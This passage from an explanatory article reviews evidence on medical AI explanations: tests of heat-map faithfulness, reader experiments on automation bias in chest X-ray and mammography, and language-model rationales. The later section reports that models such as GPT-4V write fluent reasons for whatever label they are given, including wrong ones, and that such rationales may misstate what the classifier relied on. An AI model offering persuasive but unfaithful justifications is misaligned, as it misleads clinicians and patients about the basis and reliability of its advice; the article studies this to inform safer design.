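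To test faithfulness, Jaheen replaced part of the breast with values blended from the neighbouring pixels, starting with either the map's highest-ranked pixels or its lowest-ranked ones. Across the methods tested, replacing the highest-ranked pixels first lowered the cancer score more than replacing the lowest-ranked first in 94% to 99% of images. This test is easy to pass, because a map only has to do better than an uninformative one, and most maps passed even though many of them missed the cancer.

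Jaheen then replaced the cancer in the images with surrounding tissue. The score fell less in dense breasts than in others, which suggests that the networks were relying less on the cancer there. Some of the misplaced heat may therefore have accurately shown that the networks were using something other than the cancer. Much of the difference in the maps' accuracy between dense and other breasts also came from the mix of cases, since dense breasts more often had clusters of tiny calcium specks, which all the maps located badly. The images were digitised films, and every one contained a lesion that a radiologist had found, so the percentages may not apply to modern screening.

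### Scrambling the network

In 2018, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues proposed a simple test of faithfulness in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, until nothing it had learned remained. A heat map that explains the network should change completely. Grad-CAM maps and maps of the plain gradient for each pixel did change. Guided backpropagation, which produces crisp, detailed pictures by discarding negative gradients, gave almost the same map as before.

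Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on images with shuffled labels, so that the networks could only memorise wrong answers. Maps made by guided backpropagation still highlighted plausible parts of the image. They also compared such maps with the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without using the network, and found them strikingly similar. A map can therefore look convincing simply because it traces the object in the picture.

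Whether a heat-map method passes the scrambling test depends partly on the images and the threshold used. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) repeated the test with images containing several objects, only one of which determined the label, and this time guided backpropagation passed. It also passed on chest X-rays in a test by Arun and colleagues, which required the maps from before and after scrambling the network's weights to be less alike than the maps of two randomly chosen patients. None of these papers disputes the principle that a map that doesn't depend on the network can't explain it.

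Arun and colleagues tested eight methods on X-rays of pneumonia and of collapsed lungs, and every method failed at least one of their criteria. Five methods failed the scrambling test, which checks whether the heat map changes when the network's training is scrambled, for collapsed lungs, and two failed it for pneumonia. Grad-CAM passed both times. XRAI, which scores whole regions instead of single pixels, failed both times, although it was the best of the eight at locating disease. A hospital that chose the method that best located disease would therefore have chosen one whose heat maps barely changed when the training was scrambled.

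They also trained the same network twice from different random starting points and compared the heat maps on a scale where 1 means identical. For collapsed lungs, the average similarity ranged from 0.18 to 0.64, depending on the heat map method. Pairs of networks trained to outline collapsed lungs reached 0.98. So a doctor might see the red patch move after a software update even if the diagnosis stayed the same. Both maps could still be faithful, because two networks can reach the same answer from different features.

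### Heat maps against radiologists' outlines

For pneumonia, Arun and colleagues compared each heat map with a box that a radiologist had drawn around the disease. They also tested the average of all the boxes from earlier patients, using the same average for every film. The average box scored 0.47 out of 1, better than seven of the eight heat map methods. The exception, XRAI, scored 0.52, and a network trained to draw boxes scored 0.60. Pneumonia tends to appear in similar places, so a map can score fairly well without containing any information about the patient.

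Harvard Medical School's *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time* describes a larger comparison from 2022, led by Pranav Rajpurkar, Matthew Lungren and Adriel Saporta. They tested seven methods on ten findings commonly diagnosed on chest X-rays, and all seven located the findings less well than radiologists did. Grad-CAM was the best of the seven, according to *In-Depth Evaluation of Saliency Maps for Interpreting Convolutional Neural Network Decisions*.

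The human standard came from a separate group of radiologists, who marked the same films. As *Beyond Diagnosis* (2025) explains, a radiologist or heat map scores a hit if its most representative point falls inside the reference outline. Chapagai and colleagues applied this measure to the same collection of films with newly trained networks, and got these results for 520 findings:

| | Hits |
|---|---|
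| Radiologists | 88.8% |
| Grad-CAM on a convolutional network | 57.5% |
| Grad-CAM on a vision transformer | 38.1% |

A vision transformer is a newer type of network that divides an image into patches and calculates how they relate to each other. In the study by Chapagai and colleagues, Grad-CAM suited this type of network poorly, and two other methods agreed with each other much better than either did with Grad-CAM.

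The averages combine very different results for different findings. On films from the hospital that supplied the training data, the convolutional network's maps hit an enlarged heart 96% of the time, but on films from Hanoi they hit thickening of the lung's lining only 5% of the time. An enlarged heart is easier to hit because it is big and in a predictable place. *Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs* (2026) corrects for this by moving each predicted box elsewhere without changing its size, and checking whether the original location scores better. The automated methods passed this check on only a minority of findings, but the check is demanding. In one version, radiologists' boxes passed on only four of eight findings.

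### Newer methods and newer tests

Some recent methods do better on parts of these tests. *DD-CAM* reports an overlap score with radiologists' boxes 4.4 times that of Grad-CAM. Its score was 0.26 out of 1, calculated by dividing the shared area by the total area the two regions cover. About 69% of the area it highlighted still lay outside the boxes. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) builds a transformer that shows how much each image patch contributes to the answer, and its maps change substantially when the researchers randomise the weights.

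Other researchers have deleted parts of the image instead of scrambling the network. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, tested seven methods on a transformer that classifies breast MRI scans. They removed patches in order of their rank on each heat map and recorded how fast the network's confidence fell. If a map is faithful, confidence should drop sharply early on, so average confidence over the whole process should be low.

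Removing a patch is difficult. Painting it black creates an image unlike any in the network's training data, so confidence may fall because the image is unfamiliar. A transformer can instead leave the patch out of its calculations entirely, which is called attention masking.

| Order of removal | Average confidence, patches painted black | Average confidence, attention masking |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.512 |
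| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.417 |

Grad-CAM seems hardly better than chance when tested with black patches, but it is clearly better than chance when tested with attention masking, where it also beats HiResCAM, a later method intended to be more faithful. The masking results deserve more weight because they don't depend on strange images, but they come from one network, which classified only 57% of the test scans correctly.

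Grad-CAM did worse in a chest X-ray experiment in *Saliency-driven explainable deep learning in medical imaging*. The researchers used the heat map to choose which part of each image to keep, then measured how well the network could still classify it. Grad-CAM scored 0.594, while a random choice of pixels scored 0.683. The researchers advise caution about the measure because Grad-CAM's maps looked more focused than those of better-scoring methods. This is a weak reason, since Adebayo and colleagues had shown that a map's appearance can mislead. A better reason is that random pixels scored well, which suggests that scattered fragments of an X-ray preserve most of what the network needs. The test may therefore penalise any map that marks a single region.

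### Heat maps on wrong answers

The emergency doctor needs to know whether this alert is false, and a map can pass the scrambling test without helping her tell. Chapagai and colleagues examined whether maps could help identify false alerts, using 303,768 decisions by each of two networks on films from the United States and Vietnam. Both networks' Grad-CAM maps passed the scrambling test. Between 47% and 66% of the networks' positive findings were wrong, depending on the network and hospital, so there were many errors to detect.

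For each positive finding, the researchers calculated how strongly the heat was concentrated on the chest, then measured how often a correct finding had a more concentrated map than a wrong one. Chance would give 50%. At the hospital that supplied the training data, the figure was 48% for the convolutional network and 52% for the transformer. The same comparison using the networks' own confidence gave 65% and 66%. Rescaling a map's colours can therefore remove confidence, the more useful of the two signals.

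The maps were informative only on the films from Hanoi, where the convolutional network's figure rose to 62%, though its confidence reached 69%. About 57% of its positive findings there were false. Keeping only the half with the highest confidence reduced this share to 42%, while keeping the half with the most concentrated maps reduced it to 50%. At the training hospital, selecting findings by their maps left a slightly higher share of errors than keeping them all. A doctor who had learned to trust concentrated maps in one hospital could therefore be misled in another.

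Some of the apparent errors at the training hospital may have been mistakes in the labels, which software had extracted from written reports. The measure of concentration was also crude because it covered the whole chest, so heat over the healthy lung counted as much as heat over the diseased one. A radiologist can check whether the hot patch lies on a shadow and whether the shadow looks like pneumonia, which might expose mistakes that this measure missed.

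## What heat maps do to diagnostic decisions

When the emergency doctor reads a heat map, she can use her knowledge of where pneumonia can and can't appear, which Chapagai and colleagues' measure of concentration didn't include.

### How a misplaced heat map could help

Explanations can expose a bad model. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* gives the example of a model that predicted which intensive care patients would die in hospital. Closer inspection showed that one of its strong predictors was a visit from a priest, so the model could become inaccurate if priests changed their visiting habits.

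Heat maps may also expose errors in single images. *Medical image pretraining-based transfer learning for generalizable and robust diagnosis* examines Grad-CAM maps of bone tumours on X-rays. The maps covered the diagnostically relevant areas when the network was right and missed them when it was wrong. The paper describes representative examples, so it doesn't establish how often a wrong answer comes with a misplaced map.

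A heat map would be very useful if its red patch often fell outside the lungs on false pneumonia alerts but rarely did on correct ones. Suppose this happened on 40% of false alerts and 2% of correct ones. A patch outside the lungs would then have a likelihood ratio of 2 ÷ 40, or 0.05, and would lower the probability of pneumonia after an alert from 65% to about 8%. But the other 60% of false alerts would still have a patch over the lungs. A doctor who saw one of those should raise her estimate to about 75%, even though the patient doesn't have pneumonia.

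A heat map can protect patients only if it looks different when the model's answer is wrong, and the doctor notices the difference and acts on it. An emergency doctor sees a single map while treating a patient, whereas a researcher auditing a model has time to compare hundreds.

### A biased model and 457 clinicians

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested whether clinicians act on a suspicious heat map. The University of Michigan's news report is about this experiment. The participants were 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants from 13 US states. They read online descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. For each patient, they judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic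 obstructive pulmonary disease was responsible.

Each clinician judged two patients without AI, which gave a baseline accuracy of 73.0%, and then six patients with it. A standard model made the predictions for three of the six, and a deliberately biased one, such as the model that used age to predict pneumonia, made them for the other three. The researchers randomly assigned clinicians to see the predictions with or without heat maps.

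| Change in accuracy from baseline | Prediction only | Prediction and heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

With the biased model, clinicians who saw heat maps did about 2.3 points better than those who didn't (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2), a difference that could easily be due to chance. The maps may have done slight harm, or they may have recovered nearly two-thirds of the 11.3 points lost because of the biased model. They are unlikely to have recovered nearly all of that loss, but the experiment doesn't prove that they had no effect.

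The extra gain from heat maps with the standard model is also uncertain, because the confidence intervals for the two gains (0.5 to 5.2 points and 2.0 to 6.9 points) overlap heavily.

Random assignment separates the effect of the heat map from the effect of the prediction, which makes this a good test of the hope that heat maps help clinicians notice a model's errors. The biased models also gave clinicians a fair chance to notice a problem, since a map that highlights bone is a poor explanation for pneumonia. Perhaps some clinicians noticed the odd location but attributed it to an inaccurate map rather than a wrong diagnosis. Heat maps are so coarse that the highlighted area often extends past the edge of a lung even when the diagnosis is right, and a doctor who has learned to overlook this may also overlook signs of a real error.

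The clinicians were not radiologists, however, and they were reading about patients they would never treat. A specialist who looks at images all day might be quicker to see that a map makes no sense.

### A mammography experiment in which heat maps helped

*Evaluating Cognitive Biases in AI-Assisted Mammography Interpretation* (Pesapane, Latronico and colleagues, *European Radiology*, 2026) tested specialists, and its results support heat maps. Six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms in three sessions, first without AI, then with the AI's BI-RADS category, and finally with both the category and a Grad-CAM heat map. The sessions were at least a month apart, according to *AI can mislead radiologists*, AuntMinnieEurope's report on the study.

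Without telling the radiologists, the researchers moved the AI's category up or down by one step in 30% of cases. They counted how often radiologists followed the altered advice. In half of these cases the advice appeared before the radiologist's own decision, and in the other half after a first reading.

| Altered cases in which the advice misled the reader | Category only | Category and heat map |
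|---|---|---|
| Advice first (automation bias) | 65 of 180 (36.1%) | 32 of 180 (17.8%) |
| Advice after a first reading (anchoring) | 61 of 180 (33.9%) | 31 of 180 (17.2%) |

The anchoring figures are the stricter test because they count cases in which a radiologist abandoned a correct first impression. When radiologists saw the advice first, they might have chosen the wrong category even without it, since neighbouring BI-RADS categories are easy to confuse.

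Both rates fell by about half. Accuracy on the unaltered cases was 90.1% with the AI and heat maps, compared with 86.2% without help, so the radiologists hadn't simply begun to reject whatever the AI suggested. They might still have rejected some good advice they would have taken without the heat maps. Ruling that out requires comparing the second and third sessions on the unaltered cases.

The two least experienced radiologists benefited most. Their rate of automation bias fell from 41.7% to 20.0%, while the rate for the two most experienced fell from 30.0% to about 17%. Each percentage is based on only 60 judgements by two radiologists, and Pesapane's team advises caution in comparing the groups.

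### Third session, third look

All six radiologists completed the sessions in the same order. When they first saw the heat maps, they were reading the mammograms for the third time and had already seen 60 cases with altered advice. A radiologist who had noticed that the AI was often off by a category might have trusted it less in the last session, with or without a heat map. The month between sessions would have helped her forget particular films, but she could have kept her general impression of the AI.

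The researchers could have dealt with this by showing heat maps to half of the radiologists in the second session and to the other half in the third. They could also have added a fourth session with the category alone. If bias had stayed low in that session without the heat maps, experience with the AI would be a likely explanation.

Adjusting for other differences in the data also shrinks the effect. The researchers estimated that heat maps multiplied the odds of automation bias by 0.56 after adjustment, compared with 0.38 in the raw counts. Applied to the starting rate of 36.1%, the adjusted figure implies a fall to about 24%, instead of the observed 17.8%. That would still be a worthwhile improvement, but smaller than the observed drop of about half.

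Six readers are a small sample, however many films they read. One unusually sceptical reader in the third session would noticeably change the total, and six other readers might react differently to the same maps.

The way the researchers created the errors may matter more than either problem. Grad-CAM calculates its heat map from the network, and the researchers changed the network's category afterward. Unless they also changed the maps, each one still corresponded to the original category. If the network put a mass in category 4 (suspicious) and the researchers changed this to category 3 (probably benign), the radiologist would see reassuring advice next to a map of the areas that had led the network to rate the mass as suspicious.

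When a network makes its own mistake, its heat map comes from the same calculation as the wrong answer, so the two may well look consistent. An experiment that changes the answer but not the map could therefore make heat maps seem better at exposing errors than they are in practice.

It's unclear how much this helped the radiologists, because a rescaled map looks much the same for a category 3 mass as for a category 4 mass. The map may just have prompted them to look at the lesion again. If so, a plain circle around the lesion should work as well as a heat map, which would be easy to test.

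### Heat maps drawn by a radiologist

*The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists’ decisions* also used altered BI-RADS categories but found no benefit from heat maps. In this online experiment, 92 radiologists each assigned a category to each breast in 15 mammograms. Eight of the 30 suggested categories were wrong, six by one step and two by two steps.

Three of the seven groups of radiologists differed in the explanations available to them. One could see the AI's suggestion alone, another could also open a heat map, and the third could open both a heat map and a bar chart of features such as the shape and density of a mass. The three groups' error rates did not differ significantly. Across all seven groups, radiologists were right 78% of the time when the suggestion was right and 28% when it was wrong.

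People opened the heat maps in 83% of the cases where they could, and in 52% they did so before seeing the suggestion, so the lack of benefit wasn't because people ignored the heat maps.

A senior radiologist, not an AI, drew these heat maps by colouring the area that seemed most likely to be abnormal. Such a map marks a suspicious area whether the suggested category is right or wrong, so its location gives readers little help in deciding whether to accept the category. The colours did indicate a rough probability of cancer, with red for high, yellow for low and green for none expected, and a careful reader could have compared them with the suggestion. But three colours provide only a coarse check for an error of one step on a five-step scale.

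The comparison was also too small to detect a modest benefit, with around 13 radiologists in each of the seven groups if the groups were about equal in size. The participants used their own computers, and 71% had never worked with AI or older detection software.

The other four groups had every explanation available, and the researchers tried to change their attitudes to AI instead. One group watched a video about the strengths of medical AI, another watched one about its weaknesses, a third heard about both, and the fourth saw no video. The videos made no significant difference either. However, radiologists who consulted a wrong suggestion and still gave the right category spent an average of 89 seconds on the case, compared with 79 seconds overall. The extra time may have helped them, or those who were already suspicious may have taken longer.

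### A heat map before the answer

If radiologists like to see the heat map first, perhaps the software should always show it first. The doctor would then have a chance to judge the location before the word "pneumonia" could anchor her. Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, used this order with 54 student radiographers and 40 qualified ones. (Some radiographers are trained to report on X-rays as well as take them.)

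Each participant received three examinations of an arm, wrist or hand, chosen at random from a set of 21. For each image, they decided whether it showed an injury or disease, saw a heat map, and decided again. After the last image in each examination, they learned the AI's answer and its confidence score and gave a final decision.

The researchers used a real model, so its errors were genuine, unlike those in the mammography experiments. The model had done well in laboratory tests but got only 12 of these 21 examinations right. In one case, it missed an abnormality with 99.3% confidence.

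| Average accuracy | Before any AI | After heat map | After AI's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right, students | 44.3% | 40.8% | 57.3% |
| AI right, qualified | 50.5% | 52.6% | 65.2% |
| AI wrong, students | 59.0% | 53.3% | 49.4% |
| AI wrong, qualified | 68.6% | 65.5% | 64.3% |

In the bottom two rows, accuracy fell slightly after people saw the heat map and again after they saw the wrong answer. A useful heat map should have raised accuracy, or at least prepared people to reject that answer. The declines were not statistically significant, but they give no sign that the heat map did either.

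The heat map's clearest effect was to lower accuracy on examinations that contained an injury or disease. Average accuracy on these fell significantly, from 65.9% to 57.6%, after people saw the map, then rose to 72.4% after they saw the AI's answer. Rainey and colleagues conclude that the heat map was detrimental in these cases. A map that missed the fracture, or covered half the hand, may have made people doubt something they had correctly seen.

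The rise after the AI's answer is harder to interpret. Participants made their earlier decisions about one image at a time, but their final decision was about the whole examination. Because a fracture may be visible from only one angle, some of the improvement could come from having seen every image. The fall after the heat map doesn't have this problem, because participants made both of those decisions about the same image.

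The students said the heat map had changed their mind 23.5% of the time, compared with 14.3% for the qualified radiographers. Both groups trusted AI less by the end. On a scale from 0 to 5, average trust fell from 4.1 to 3.4 among students and from 3.9 to 3.2 among qualified radiographers. But the experiment was rough, since unaided accuracy was little better than guessing and about 43% of the participants looked at the X-rays on their phones.

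### Better than what?

Most published results sound more favourable than these. Of the 34 studies in Ud Din and colleagues' review that directly measured diagnostic decisions, 23 reported a positive effect of explanations, six had mixed results, four found no effect and one found a negative effect. However, the review counts a study as positive even if the improvement may have come entirely from the AI's answer.

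In Jin and colleagues' 2024 study, which the review rates as one of the most rigorous, 35 neurosurgeons graded brain tumours on 25 MRI scans. They were right 82.5% of the time on their own, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% when they also saw a heat map. The prediction and heat map together improved accuracy by six points over no AI, but the heat map added 0.8 of a point to the prediction alone, which was not significant. When the heat map led neurosurgeons to change a decision, 31% of the changes were mistakes.

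*Evaluating Explainable AI on a Multi-Modal Medical Imaging Task* (2022) included a survey of six neurosurgeons, who expected a heat map to pick out the features within a tumour that indicate its grade. They also gave some types of MRI image priority over others. Because their task was to judge how aggressive the tumour was, they may have had little use for a patch of colour marking its location, which would show them roughly what they could already see.

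The same problem can affect studies that seem to show a benefit from the map itself. In *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images*, three radiologists improved from 96.7% to 99.9% and read about 25% faster with heat maps. But they had already read all 912 images once without them, so practice may explain the gain.

The evidence is also uncertain because the median study in the review had only 10 clinicians, and Ud Din's team rated about 60% of the studies as having a high risk of bias. Of the few studies that explicitly tested safety, only two had positive results. Both used methods designed to make clinicians compare cases or weigh opposing arguments, rather than an ordinary heat map.

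Two other experiments in the review compared heat maps with the AI's answer alone and found no benefit. Colour-coded maps did not improve the accuracy of 16 orthopaedists. In Olya Rezaeian's breast cancer experiment, 28 clinicians made less accurate diagnoses with maps showing the tumour's location than with the simplest version of the system.

### Explaining the disagreement

The four experiments that looked separately at wrong advice differ in several ways that could explain their results:

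| | Readers | AI's errors | Did the map reveal them? | Effect of adding the map when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jabbour and colleagues | 457 hospital clinicians | Biased models, such as one that used age | Often, by marking the wrong tissue | Slightly fewer errors, not significant |
| Pesapane and colleagues | 6 breast radiologists | Category moved one step | Possibly, if the map stayed unaltered | About half as many errors |
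| *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists’ decisions* | 92 radiologists | Category moved one or two steps | Probably seldom | No significant difference |
| Rainey and colleagues | 94 students and radiographers | Genuine mistakes | Unclear | Slightly more errors, not significant |

A heat map can show that a model relied on the wrong part of the body, as a model that uses age to diagnose pneumonia may do. If the model uses the right mass but misjudges its shape, the map will be well placed even though the answer is wrong. Developers could sort a system's past errors into these two types before deciding whether to show a map. If most errors are misjudgements of the right area, a heat map will mostly make those errors more convincing.

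Even a revealing heat map did not help Jabbour's clinicians much, perhaps because they lacked the skill to interpret it. Breast radiologists can recognize a suspicious mass and tell whether the map highlights it. However, skilled readers also have less to gain from a correct mark. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI advice on x-rays improves interpretation among nonexperts* describes an experiment led by Susanne Gaube in which AI annotations on chest X-rays clearly improved the accuracy of emergency and internal medicine physicians but helped radiologists only slightly. The people who benefit most from correct marks may therefore be the least able to spot misplaced ones. Pesapane's least experienced readers seem to be an exception because they improved most, but there were only two of them, and both were breast radiologists.

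Jabbour's team randomly assigned people to see the heat map or not, while Pesapane's readers always saw it last. That fixed order could produce a favourable result in Pesapane's experiment even if heat maps had no effect.

For these reasons, Jabbour's results deserve more weight, at least for doctors who aren't radiologists. The emergency doctor is in a similar position to the clinicians in Jabbour's experiment, and her heat map comes from the same calculation as the alert. Pesapane's results justify further testing of heat maps with specialists, but not relying on them as a safeguard. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Mammography*, a 2026 review by Pesapane's own group, found that tests with readers remain uncommon and called for more research into whether explanations improve decisions or only make the AI's output more persuasive.

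One experiment could distinguish between most of these explanations. Researchers would collect a network's real errors and show each one to different radiologists with no map, with the network's own map, with a map that contradicts the answer, or with a plain outline of the area the network's map highlights. Each radiologist would see all four versions, on different patients and in random order, along with enough correct answers to measure underreliance.

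If Pesapane's readers benefited because the maps contradicted the altered advice, the contradictory map should reduce errors and the network's own map should not. If they benefited from a second look at the lesion, the outline should do as well as the network's map. If they had become wary of the AI by the third session, none of the maps should make much difference once the order is random.

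## Long and fluent written rationales

The emergency doctor's screen also shows a paragraph beside the film. It mentions a dense area with blurred edges and a pattern typical of infection. A radiologist who dictated that paragraph would probably have noticed those features before thinking of pneumonia, but software often produces the diagnosis first and then generates reasons for it.

### Reasons for a fixed answer

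A language model writes by repeatedly predicting the next word from all the text it has so far. If a developer gives it a photograph of a mole and asks it to explain the label "melanoma", it will most likely argue for melanoma, just as it would argue for "harmless mole" if given that label. The model therefore also produces reasons for a wrong label, and they may read as well as the reasons for a correct one.

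In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), one network classified photographs of skin, and GPT-4V, a language model that also accepts images, then explained the network's answer. In one case, the network misclassified an irregular but benign mole as a melanoma. The rationale covered the usual signs of melanoma and included the sentence "The shape of one half does not match the other half". That may well have been true, since benign moles of this type are often lopsided, but it didn't show that the mole was cancer. Xu and colleagues note that the rationales rarely contained invented signs and more often cited faint or ambiguous ones.

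Kayser and colleagues built a chest X-ray system with its own text generator, which receives the classifier's feature maps and predicted finding. They trained the generator on sentences from radiology reports that link a finding to its evidence, so it learned how radiologists describe findings, including how certain they sound. If the classifier wrongly predicts pneumonia, the generator still writes the kind of sentence a radiologist would write about pneumonia.

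A model asked to reason step by step may still give its diagnosis before its reasons. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues instructed GPT-4 to diagnose patients and explain its reasoning in steps. In the example they print, GPT-4 names a melanoma of the eye that has spread in the first sentence, then gives its reasons. The model generates each word based on the words before it, so these reasons depend on the diagnosis just as they would if someone had supplied it. The diagnosis was correct, but one of the reasons, headed "Pathological Confirmation", was that surgeons had removed the eye, which doesn't confirm the diagnosis until someone examines the tissue.

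A coherent rationale should therefore tell the emergency doctor very little about whether the alert is correct. If the software writes a coherent rationale for 98% of correct alerts and 96% of false ones, the likelihood ratio is 1.02, so the probability of pneumonia after the alert stays at about 65%.

The facts in a rationale can be a better guide to whether the advice is right than its coherence. Kayser and colleagues asked three radiologists to rate how much correct information each explanation contained, and explanations of wrong advice generally contained much less. A doctor could use this difference to catch errors by checking every claim against the film. But she would need to read the film well enough to do so, and if that were easy for her, she might not need the software.

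### Faithfulness of text

A rationale can also describe the film correctly but misstate what the classifier did. In Xu's experiments, GPT-4V explained a separate network's answer. It could point out an irregular border, but the network might have reacted to something else. Kayser's text generator is closer to the classifier because it works from the same feature maps, but its training rewarded it for sounding like a radiologist's report, not for reporting what raised the classifier's score. In Spitzer's experiment, one model wrote both the diagnosis and the reasons, but Spitzer and colleagues acknowledge earlier findings that such explanations can be unfaithful, in which case they do little to help anyone verify the model's reasoning.

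A researcher can test a rationale by changing the feature it cites. If the text attributes "melanoma" to an irregular border, the researcher can smooth the border in the photograph and run the classifier again. If the score barely moves, the border was not an important reason. The researcher can also give the text generator a label that the classifier rejected. If the rationale for that label is worded just as confidently, the confident wording carries no information about the classifier's choice. Kayser and colleagues cite several groups that measure the faithfulness of written explanations, but they collected ratings of factual correctness for their own rationales.

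Unfaithful text can hide faults that a heat map might reveal. For example, if a network diagnoses a collapsed lung from the chest tube, a generator that has learned how radiologists describe collapsed lungs will probably still write about the edge of the lung.

### Length, fluency and factual content

Studies of written rationales often change several properties of the text at once. A developer could shorten the emergency doctor's paragraph to "Right lower zone dense, edges blurred." The developer could then lengthen this by adding facts about the patient, such as whether the shadow was there last month, or general facts about pneumonia. Rewriting it in polished sentences would make it more fluent without adding facts. The developer could also make it sound more or less certain, or get a fact wrong, without changing its length.

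An experiment that compares a written rationale with no rationale can't separate the effects of length, polish, confident tone and a single persuasive detail. If doctors accept more wrong advice when they see the rationale, any of these might be the reason. To isolate length, researchers would need to pad a rationale with general statements, keep its facts and tone the same, and show the original and padded versions with both right and wrong advice.

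Favourable results have the same problem. Dermatologists in a study by Chanda and colleagues became more accurate when they saw an explanation, but the explanation combined words with highlighted areas of the lesion, so it is unclear whether the words helped.

### Text and heat maps on 80 chest X-rays

Kayser and colleagues tested written rationales separately from heat maps. They recruited 85 doctors and medical students who had learned to read chest X-rays but weren't radiologists. Each participant saw 80 films online, along with some information about the patient and one finding suggested by the AI. The suggestion appeared alone for 20 films, with a Grad-CAM heat map for 20, with a written rationale for 20, and with both for 20. The researchers randomised the order of the four formats and told participants that each came from a different AI model, although the same classifier had made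 every suggestion. They chose the films so that the classifier's suggestions were right 70% of the time.

Participants decided whether the suggested finding was definitely present, maybe present or not present. Across all the films, their accuracy did not differ significantly between formats. But when the AI was wrong, they were 7.3 percentage points less accurate with the rationale alone than with the rationale and heat map together, and 6.2 points less accurate than with the heat map alone. Each person saw only about six wrong suggestions per format, so 7.3 points is less than half an extra mistake per person.

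Both of those comparisons are with formats that included a heat map. The clearest loss compared with the suggestion alone was in the narrower group of cases where the AI was wrong but the rationale contained a relatively large amount of correct information. In those cases, people who saw the rationale were 10.1 points more likely to agree with the AI.

Equal averages can hide a trade-off, as in the invented table of 100 X-rays. If text alone and text with a heat map had the same overall accuracy, text alone's 7.3-point loss on the 30% of films the AI got wrong would be balanced by a gain of about 3.1 points on the other 70%. With an AI that was right 90% of the time, the same differences would put text alone about two points ahead. A developer testing a very accurate system could therefore conclude that adding the heat map reduced accuracy.

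Kayser and colleagues sorted the cases by whether the AI was right and whether the explanation's rating for correct information was in the upper or lower half:

| | Less correct explanation | More correct explanation |
|---|---|---|
| AI wrong | Revealing | Misleading |
| AI right | Confusing | Convincing |

In one revealing case, the AI wrongly suggested atelectasis (partial collapse of a lung), and the poor explanations helped participants see the mistake. In a misleading case, it wrongly suggested bleeding into the air sacs, and well-rated explanations led participants to agree. Confusing explanations, such as one that accompanied a correct suggestion of aspiration (inhaling food or fluid), can lead doctors to reject a correct diagnosis.

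Making rationales more factual may not help in misleading cases. If the man in the emergency department has heart failure, the statement "there is increased density in the lower right lung" may be true, but it also makes the wrong diagnosis more believable.

The results for heat maps followed the pattern in the table fairly closely. When the explanation was misleading or confusing, participants who saw only a heat map were 4.9 points less accurate than those who saw no explanation. The effect of text depended less on the quality of the explanation. When the advice was right but the explanation was poor, participants were 6.6 points more accurate with text than with a heat map, apparently because they kept agreeing with the AI even when its reasons were bad. Across all the films, they agreed with it 67.3% of the time with text alone and an average of 63.8% of the time in the other formats.

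The combination of text and a heat map did best when the explanation was revealing or convincing. In those cases, the estimated accuracy was about 84% with both and 77% with text alone. Perhaps participants compared the two and became suspicious when, for example, the text described the base of the right lung but the red patch was somewhere else. Kayser and colleagues think people combined the visual and written cues, but the experiment didn't track what participants compared. The main figures also aren't corrected for the number of comparisons, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

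Participants preferred formats that included text. When they ranked the four formats, 40% put text with a heat map first, 39% put text alone first, and only 7% put the heat map alone first. They also judged the heat-map system to be 17% less accurate than the text system, although the two were equally accurate. Participants were most easily misled when they saw text alone, which a hospital might well pick if it let its clinicians choose.

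### Lay people and the persuasive answer

Xu and colleagues tested written rationales on 623 members of the public and 153 primary care physicians (*Divergent impacts of explainable AI for dermatological diagnosis on clinicians versus lay people*, *Nature Medicine*, August 2026). They randomly assigned each participant to one of four formats, with the AI's advice coming either before or after the person's own answer. Every format showed the AI's answer and its confidence. One showed only these, and the others added a heat map, similar images with the same diagnosis, or a written rationale.

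The lay people looked at 12 photographs and decided whether each showed a melanoma or a harmless mole. The AI was right about ten and wrong about two. Their overall accuracy rose from 69.7% without AI to 75.8% with it, and most of the gain came from recognising harmless moles.

| Change in lay people's accuracy | Answer only | Heat map | Similar images | Written rationale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI right | +8.6 points | +9.5 | +10.9 | +13.4 |
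| AI wrong | −14.6 | −15.3 | −17.0 | −21.1 |
| All photographs | +4.8 | +5.5 | +6.3 | +7.7 |

These detailed figures are from the preprint. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account from the lead author's department, Columbia DBMI, gives about 13% and 21% for the written rationale in the published study.

The formats rank in the same order in every row. Those that helped more when the AI was right also did more harm when it was wrong, as you would expect if explanations simply made people more willing to accept the answer. The rationale did more harm than the bare answer, but the difference was only just statistically significant.

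For lay people, the rationale still gave the best average, because the AI was usually right. Compared with the bare answer, it added 4.8 points when the AI was right and subtracted 6.5 when it was wrong, so it raises the average if the AI is right more than about 58% of the time. That average treats all errors alike, although ignoring a melanoma may be fatal and worrying about a harmless mole may only waste a visit to the doctor.

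Lay people were also poor judges of the text itself. When the AI was right, low-quality rationales raised accuracy by about 12 points more than low-quality heat maps did. Similarly, Kayser's participants kept agreeing with correct advice that was poorly explained. Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* (MIT) that non-experts found vague or generic explanations more convincing. A generic statement is harder to fault because it makes no claim about the particular mole that a person could check.

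### Which format helped physicians

The physicians had a harder task. They saw 12 photographs of skin conditions and typed as many as three possible diagnoses for each. The main conditions were eczema, Lyme disease, a common rash called pityriasis rosea and a rare lymphoma of the skin. Without AI, the physicians' first diagnosis was right 11.5% of the time.

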